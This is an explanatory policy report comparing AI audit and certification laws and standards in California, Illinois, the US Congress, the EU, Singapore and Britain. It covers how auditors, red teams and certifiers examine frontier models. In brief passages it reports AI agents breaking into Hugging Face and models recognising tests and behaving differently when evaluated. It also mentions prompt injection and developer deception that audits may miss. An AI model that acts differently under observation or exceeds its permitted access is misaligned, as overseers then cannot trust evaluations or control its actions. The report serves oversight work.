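SB 813 lost much of its content before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June draft, which would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard to identify systems that went well beyond it. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill.

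The final text does not require any public body to write a safety standard that IVOs must apply. The Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But each IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same model, one much more strictly than the other, and both could advertise their state designation.

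The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation, and the agency might not finish its criteria until 2028, so the legislature might not receive a report until 2029.

The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first join a public register. An auditor may not examine a system it helped to design, or assign an employee who was responsible for the audited work at the client within the past 12 months. Its report must list anything it could not examine, and it must keep the evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

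The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work for a leading AI developer can give it a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's skill, because applicants don't have to pass a test. An applicant describes its services in up to 500 words, lists any qualifications and submits its operating procedure. The law does require auditors to assign competent staff to each audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountancy firms therefore don't have to meet two sets of rules, but their profession's rules were not written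 with AI models in mind.

Secrecy may be the greater weakness. An auditor gives its report to the client, and neither law makes the client publish it. Suppose a developer hires three auditors to examine its protections against biological misuse, and two find serious faults. The developer can publish only the third, favourable report, which would mislead the public even if every auditor was honest. Designating better certifiers would not solve this problem, because a developer could still choose which results to release.

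California's legislators had tried before to make AI audits compulsory. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the final version did not. Bills on companion chatbots and health care also lost their audit requirements. By July 2026, no requirement for independent AI audits had become law in California, according to the Assembly committee. A voluntary scheme was probably the most that could pass.

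Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the laws, telling CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also welcomed them but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also hire an outside auditor every year to examine its internal controls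 and its compliance with the law.

Unlike in California, the state sees the audit result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer can probably keep a rehearsal audit private, but it must still undergo the official one.

The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that more than doubles a biology student's chance of planning a successful attack. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the result honestly and kept its promise, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether doubling is too high a limit. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass while one with a demanding framework fails.

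This might tempt developers to make vaguer promises. The law discourages that somewhat by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects and developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Outsiders can then see when a promise has been weakened, but they would have to notice and object themselves, since the annual audit checks compliance rather than the strength of the promises.

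Illinois also relies on auditing standards that barely exist. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the state does not license auditors. Financial auditors have agreed methods for deciding how many invoices to examine, but there is no agreed way to decide how many attempts to jailbreak a model are enough.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Publicity and legal trouble may worry developers more. Cooley, a law firm that advises AI companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance or gaps between policy and practice. That risk is a good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, but Illinois requires every large frontier developer to accept it.

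OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly committee. Developers that already spend heavily on safety have a reason to want such a law, because it makes their rivals pay for audits too. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones, though the revenue threshold exempts most small companies.

Other governments already require outside examination of some technology companies. Cooley compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and with Vietnam's AI law, which requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. Like the Illinois law, the EU audits concern how a company handles risk, so they may be the better precedent.

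### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add a judgement on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois leaves out. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. LegiScan's September record listed it as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month, and hoped to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House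 floor. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### Two levels of scrutiny

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would divide developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year whether it follows that framework, much as in Illinois. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not publish one that commits it to almost nothing.

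A "very large" developer must also hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The bill's test is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This test is hard to apply. A model might speed up vaccine research but also raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Two competent IVOs could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether the benefit was worth the risk. The bill doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. The Under Secretary could give guidance by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, private certifiers would settle the kind of political question that Hadfield and Clark want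 governments to decide.

The federal bill's thresholds also don't match Illinois's. A start-up with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would need an audit only under the federal bill, while a profitable company with $600 million of annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years would need one only in Illinois. The federal approach seems better at covering companies that build powerful models before they earn much. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if cheaper training allowed smaller companies to build equally dangerous models, Congress would have to pass a new law to include them.

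#### From a report to an emergency order

An IVO must report at least once every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide bad news from the government or delay it. A developer might still press the IVO to soften a draft, unless the regulations prevent that.

The developer then has 14 days to explain in writing how it will fix any problems. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether those plans are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the government a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

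An IVO must send another report within seven days if it learns between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce the findings.

If the IVO decides that weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO cannot stop the model, but the Secretary can. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that a provisional emergency order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

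The bill is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's defences against the theft of its models are inadequate and recommends a costly repair. The developer must reply, and the government will learn if the IVO thinks the reply inadequate. But the violations that lead to fines, which include refusing access, failing to hire an IVO and failing to reply, do not clearly include refusing to carry out a recommendation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules would largely determine whether the developer had to make the repair.

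#### When an IVO loses its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for any of several reasons, including misleading statements in its plan, serious failure to follow that plan, loss of independence from the AI industry, and obsolete methods. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

An IVO accused of that last failure could defend itself by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to record weaknesses in writing. They might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

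The threat of losing their licence matters more because the bill shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim proves wilful misconduct. Yet if there were only two or three IVOs, that threat could become as empty as it was for the credit rating agencies. The bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, which could at least reveal the problem early.

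#### What would happen to state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's frontier AI law among the bill's targets. California's schemes for IVOs and auditors would probably survive, since they impose no duties on developers.

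Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that limited preemption to three years. The July bill's ban on state rules has no end date. A time limit would have given Congress a reason to review the federal scheme and let states act again if the scheme failed.

There could also be a gap between state and federal audits. The ban on state rules appears to apply as soon as the bill becomes law, but the first federal audits would come up to a year later, and IVO assessments later still. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, Illinois could lose its audits just before they were due to begin in January 2028, and developers would have no audit duty for several months. Congress could avoid this by keeping state audit laws in force until federal audits begin.

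States would keep some power under the bill, since their attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could take developers to court for breaking the federal rules. A single national audit would spare developers from having to satisfy a different auditor in every state, which is an advantage if it is at least as demanding as the state audits it replaces.

### Is it too early to designate certifiers?

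The Business Software Alliance argued in its August letter that California was acting too soon. The state had not decided which uses of AI need an independent audit, or what the audit should examine, yet it was about to give some auditors official status. The alliance feared this would favour particular methods before anyone knew which worked. Its members include Microsoft and OpenAI, which might have to pay for audits, but also the accountancy firm EY, which might sell them.

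The alliance also complained that applicants would not need any minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent proof that their methods work. It wanted California to rely on national and international standards, and warned that companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits because courts could take them into account. It recommended that companies instead run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

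The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) generally supports outside assessment, but says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A state designation could make an unreliable test look authoritative.

Supporters answer that certifiers will not appear by themselves. When the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they said AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee took this as evidence that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how. The Business Software Alliance then objected to building such a framework before the state had required any audits. The two objections came from different organizations, but a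 legislature that accepted both could neither require audits nor build the framework for them.

Some of the supporters' other arguments fit the June draft better than the final law. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised a system in which the state sets public goals and accredited experts verify whether AI systems meet them. McNerney promised strong but workable standards. The final law leaves out both the goals and the standards, so its effect depends heavily on what the agency does by 2028.

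In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but said governments and industry should first build prototypes and learn from them. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The Assembly committee quotes both statements. Amodei's reason, that the dangers had arrived, supports acting soon but doesn't show that the tests have become reliable.

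Whether it is "too early" depends on what the government wants to do. Rules against conflicts of interest and false reports need no new science, so the government has little reason to delay a register of auditors. But before declaring a certifier competent, it needs evidence that the certifier's methods work, and the alliance is right that California's law requires too little. The agency could still correct this by requiring applicants to find faults planted in a test model.

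The alliance's alternative is less convincing. Risk management programmes and impact assessments are useful, but each company carries out its own. Responsible Care also had codes of practice that companies promised to follow, and the evidence suggests this was not enough.

The FRONTIER Act handles timing more neatly, because very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients. The law would create demand for certifiers without forcing developers to hire incompetent ones. But an Under Secretary who opposed the scheme, or lacked the staff to examine applicants, could prevent it from ever starting by licensing nobody. Congress could guard against this by setting a date after which government testers would do the assessments if no IVO was ready.

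States that prefer to start with a voluntary scheme need results they can learn from, but developers who can choose what to publish would mostly publish favorable ones. Connecticut and California could ask participants to register each audit before it begins and publish at least the main result, whatever it is. Legislators could then see how often certifiers found serious faults, whether different certifiers agreed, and which developers did not take part.

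## Accrediting certifiers and keeping standards current

A law that requires developers to hire a certifier works only if somebody can tell competent certifiers from incompetent ones. In most industries, a standards body writes the requirements, an accreditation body checks the certifiers, and the certifiers check companies. California has assigned accreditation to a state agency that has not yet written its criteria, but elsewhere all three roles are already filled for one kind of AI certificate.

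### The chain of trust

Certifiers check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. According to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms, rather than ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and buyers cannot easily tell which of these firms are competent.

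Two further standards therefore apply to the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers organizations that certify management systems in any field. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, combines the two. For each clause, the certifier must show where its manual meets the requirement, and assessors then record their comments. One clause requires the certifier to be a legal entity so that it can be held responsible for its certificates.

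In Britain, UKAS announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, given to BSI after a pilot that assessed BSI's technical ability and management. BSI had already reported the accreditation in November 2025, along with one from the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2025). A second certifier, ISOQAR, had been accredited by March (Manufacturing Chemist, 2026), and LRQA has since announced its own accreditation. In August, UKAS also accredited PECB, which certifies the people who set up and audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026).

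Each organization in the chain checks only the next one. UKAS examines BSI's auditors and procedures, not the AI company's models. If the standard leaves out a danger, accreditation cannot correct the omission.

BSI also has two roles. It is Britain's national standards body, which helps write ISO standards, and it sells certification against them. That gives it a commercial reason to prefer standards that many companies can meet. Accreditation is supposed to deal with this, since UKAS has to confirm that a certifier is impartial.

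### What a management certificate leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, though CEPA notes that some cover only parts of a company's AI operations. None of the certificates guarantees that a model is unbiased or safe from misuse.

The developer in the earlier example claims that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would ask who is responsible for that risk, how the company assessed it, whether staff ran the tests they had planned and what they did about bad results. The auditor would not have to test the model directly. The company also decides how much risk to accept, so in principle it could find that the model gives some dangerous help, have a senior manager accept the risk, document the decision properly and keep its certificate.

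The certificate still has some value. A company with no record of its safety tests, or nobody in charge of them, will probably miss problems, and an auditor can find these gaps quite cheaply. But the certificate is evidence about the company's habits, so a buyer who wants to know whether a model is safe also needs test results.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting this requirement because of "foundational differences" over what "risk" means and what the management system is for. The Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and rights, not risks to a company's own objectives.

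### The EU's route to compliance

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to complete a "conformity assessment" before they put them on the market. For most of these systems the provider does the assessment itself, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out. The main exception among the uses listed in the Act is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. There a provider must hire a notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has authorised, unless it has fully applied the EU's official standards. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device follows that product's existing rules, which often require a notified body too. (A notified body is no guarantee, as the scandal over faulty French breast implants showed.)

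The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what they can do, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Frontier models therefore do not go through conformity assessment merely because they are powerful. A language model would need the assessment if it were part of a hiring tool, for example, but not because of the bioweapons claim.

The Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve only in broad terms. The details come from **harmonised standards**, which EU institutions and private standards bodies produce together:

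1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard on a particular requirement in the Act.
2. A committee of experts drafts it. For AI this is JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in 2021.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies normally then hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fits the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

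After the fourth step, a company that follows the standard gains a **presumption of conformity**, meaning authorities will assume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. A company can instead prove compliance another way, but few will want the expense or the legal risk. A company that makes hiring software may therefore end up assessing itself against a standard that its employees helped to write.

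### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023 and later set a deadline of August 2025, which the committee missed. In a newsletter on AI standards, Adam Leon Smith blames the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and varied committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee had to start from scratch on those.

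About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission says they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional step to save time, to skip the formal vote and publish any draft that did well enough in the public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, which the committee would start on immediately.

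The first standard, EN 18286, was published in July 2026 and covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the *Official Journal*, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This is progress, but EN 18286 is another standard about how a company organises itself. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, which should deal more with the AI systems themselves, had not yet been published when EN 18286 came out.

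An EU amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement partly to late standards and partly to member states' slowness in setting up their own arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment.

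The postponement spared companies from guessing what the Act meant. But job applicants rejected by AI systems will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The EU had made this delay likely by tying its timetable to committees it did not control. A legislature can avoid the problem by preparing a simpler public standard that applies if the private one is late. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

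### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore looked for people who described themselves online as members, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Most of the company representatives were European, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

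In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of the committee. But in February 2026 it cited a survey by one of the committee's own groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Neither count is very good. The online search missed anyone who does not advertise their membership. The survey's results are on a platform the public cannot access, and an "independent" might be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission admits it has no official statistics and that the membership list it can see does not include employers.

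A count of members would not show how much influence each company has. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to reveal whom they represent. A company with an internal policy can also offer it as a first draft, and other members then have to argue for changes.

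Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer "best practice" to requirements that an authority can enforce. His account may be the most useful, since he had no obvious reason to criticize the committee.

#### The argument from expertise

The European Commission's main reply is that turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires industry expertise from people who build AI systems, and that companies are also the main users of the specification. The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

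It also points out that industry does not lead every working group. A body representing small businesses leads the group on risk management and quality management, and a trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for some of this participation. The consumer organisation ANEC, for instance, receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

This is a good argument for letting companies take part but a poor one for hiding who employs the participants, since a Microsoft engineer would know just as much if their employer were disclosed.

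The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, came to a fairly similar view in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026). The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

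None of this evidence shows that companies weakened a particular clause. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 even though global companies wanted to stay close to international standards, which suggests that its review can work. But the Commission checks standards against the Act, which requires only that remaining risks be "acceptable". If the committee defines "acceptable" leniently, the Commission has little basis in the Act's text for objecting.

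Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who both took part in AI standard-setting, propose that private bodies keep writing standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. Under their proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the Commission would preside over standards that involve serious political disagreement or conflicts between companies and the people their products affect. A private committee could then decide how to record a hiring system's errors, while a public process would decide how much more often the system may wrongly reject women than men. The Commission would need more staff, because writing standards takes much more work than reviewing them.

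### Singapore and Britain

Singapore has concentrated on the firms that test AI systems. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, launched a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. More than 30 organizations took part, and the tests ran from March to May. A longer-running "sandbox" followed, and by May 2026 the testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). They looked at AI agents as well as chatbots, and at risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads.

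The AI Verify Foundation announced its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* on 18 May 2026 to help companies choose a tester. It had noticed that they struggled to do so because nobody had defined what a qualified tester was (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026). Under the programme, a firm names the testing services it offers, and the foundation checks its competence in them against published guidelines. The firm must also be financially sound, have enough staff and commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts for 12 months.

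By the start of December the foundation had launched the programme and announced the first accredited firms. It is too soon to know whether these firms find more faults than unaccredited ones. The programme covers applications built on generative AI rather than frontier models, and it sets no minimum standard for them to meet. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system. It also introduces accredited firms to customers, so it promotes the industry whose quality it judges.

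Two competent testers can still get different results if they use different methods. Singapore has therefore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare. Such a standard would help more in the bioweapons example than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it covers how to question the model.

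Britain started from its existing accreditation system. UKAS presents its work on ISO/IEC 42001 as support for the government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance. That work has produced several accredited certifiers and an accredited qualification for auditors, all concerned with management systems. Britain had the consortium and the research fund for the roadmap's more ambitious aims, but it had no accredited scheme comparable to Singapore's for firms that test AI applications.

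### How to keep a certificate current

Standards take years to write and AI models change every few weeks. Certification can cope with this in four ways.

A performance standard sets the required result, so certifiers can change the test without amending the standard. Dias describes evaluators in India who wanted to use a well-known test for bias in language models that covered race, gender and religion but not caste. They had to rewrite the questions, check them with local people, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures. A standard that named the original test would have missed caste discrimination, while one that required developers to test for the kinds of discrimination common in the country would have needed no amendment.

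**Dated versions.** The "2026" in EN 18286:2026 identifies one fixed text. The committee can work on a replacement while companies keep using the current version, and it is clear which version a certificate refers to. A law should also name the dated version, because if it refers only to "the latest standard", a private committee can change people's legal duties without any public body's approval.

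Accreditations and certificates expire after a set period, so certifiers and developers have to prove themselves again. Singapore's testers must renew every year. An ISO management certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products, which is a long time for an AI system.

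**Re-certification after a material change.** The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment if a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. The exception is sensible because these systems would otherwise need reassessment almost constantly, but it makes the original description of the planned changes very important.

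### A model that changes every month

Suppose a certifier examines a new model in January. Its red team spends six weeks trying to get the model to help with biological weapons and decides that the safeguards are adequate. The certifier issues a certificate for one year, but the developer then updates the model every month.

By December the public is using a version eleven updates later than the one the red team examined. If each update had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking an important safeguard, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one had done so. Yet the certifier cannot repeat the full examination for every update, because the next version would arrive before the red team had finished.

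A cheaper approach is to run a quick automated test on every version and bring back the red team when something important changes. Before each release, the certifier asks the new version the same 10,000 secret questions and counts the dangerous answers. The certifier and developer agree that the red team will return if the count rises by 30 or more since the last full examination, or if the model gains a new way of acting in the world.

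| Month | Change to the model | Dangerous answers in 10,000 | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | New model | 40 | Runs the full examination and issues a certificate |
| February | Faster answers | 50 | Records the result |
| March | Better coding | 60 | Records the result |
| April | Training on more scientific papers | 70 | Brings back the red team |
| May | Connection to laboratory software | 70 | Has the red team test the connection |

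In April the developer has to keep the March version in service until the red team finishes. Each update had added only ten dangerous answers, so a certifier that compared each version with the previous month's would have seen nothing unusual. The certifier has to compare each version with the last one the red team examined.

In May the automated score does not change, but the danger might, because the questions test what the model writes and cannot measure what it does with laboratory equipment. The agreement therefore needs a list of important changes as well as a score. It also needs an emergency exception, so that a developer that discovers a serious hole in its safeguards can repair it at once and have the new version tested afterwards.

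A management certificate would stay valid through all of these updates without new tests by the certifier, provided the company followed its own procedure for approving changes. This is convenient, but a buyer could not learn from the certificate whether the April version was more dangerous than the March one.

### What flexibility costs

The developer in this example cannot plan its April release with confidence because it does not know whether the model will pass the automated test or need another six weeks of examination. A design standard that required a particular filter would be much more predictable. Large developers can keep offering an older version while they wait, but a small company with one product and little cash may not survive a long delay. CEPA also expects many companies to want both the ISO certificate and compliance with the European standard, and small ones may struggle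 to pay for the consultants and auditors.

Certificates are also less predictable for buyers when certifiers choose their own tests, as California's IVOs may, because some certifiers will be stricter than others. The Certification Working Group warns that buyers cannot compare certificates unless governments state consistently what certification is meant to achieve.

The loss of accountability is harder to repair. A certifier that can change its secret questions at will could replace hard ones with easy ones to please a client, and outsiders would see only that the model had passed again. Europe's decision to let standards skip the formal vote saves months but also reduces accountability, because a national body that objects to a clause may have to wait for the next version while companies rely on the current one.

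Each certificate could state the exact version of the model, the standard and the test, and the certifier could publish in advance which changes would require new red-team testing. The certifier could also keep every old set of questions, so that a government inspector could later run an earlier test on a newer model and check whether a better result came from a safer model or an easier test. Certifiers should be free to change their test questions at any time, but only a public authority should be able to change how much risk is acceptable, after giving notice and explaining why.

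## Inspecting a developer: access, depth and cost

The certifier in the last example could put its 10,000 questions to each new version of the model without visiting the developer. It would learn how the model answers, but not whether the developer's scientists use a version without safeguards, or whether a manager ignored a bad result before release. To find that out, it has to inspect the company, and the developer usually decides how much it sees.

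Brundage and colleagues call this kind of inspection **frontier AI auditing**. They define it as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether it builds and runs its systems to the applicable standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor who only verified claims would pass a developer that promised little and kept its word, which is the weakness of the Illinois law. Checking against outside standards should catch that developer, but Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria.

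They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as weapons development; unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting critical files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out wider changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

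An auditor should also look at how the developer makes decisions and what it does with its computing hardware. Records that account for only 70 per cent of the developer's computing power would worry an auditor, because the developer may have used the rest on a model it did not disclose, or may keep poor records.

### What tests cannot settle

A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and none succeeds. Even if one in 1,000 such attempts succeeded on average, the team would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. The result therefore cannot rule out a rate close to that, and if people made 100,000 such requests a year, about 100 could succeed. The number could be higher if real attackers are more skilful or persistent than the testers.

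The test may also measure the wrong thing. A model's score on multiple-choice virology questions may be a poor guide to how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. If the testers are not good at drawing out a model's abilities, the model will look safer than it is.

Some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A good score from such a model may only show how it behaves when it detects a test. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, so an auditor also needs records of what the model did in ordinary work.

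Tests also become too easy as models improve. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for its Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore judged the risk that the model could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A certifier deciding before release would not have had the evidence from those months of public use.

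### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
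| 2: moderate | Several months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
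| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, with hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Wholly new forms of deception | Several million dollars a year |

In the bioweapons example, a level 1 auditor could report that it tested the model for three weeks and found no sign that the model gives reliable help. A level 2 auditor could add that it repeated some of the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules. A buyer who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell the two audits apart, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, fairly soon, level 2 for the leading ones.

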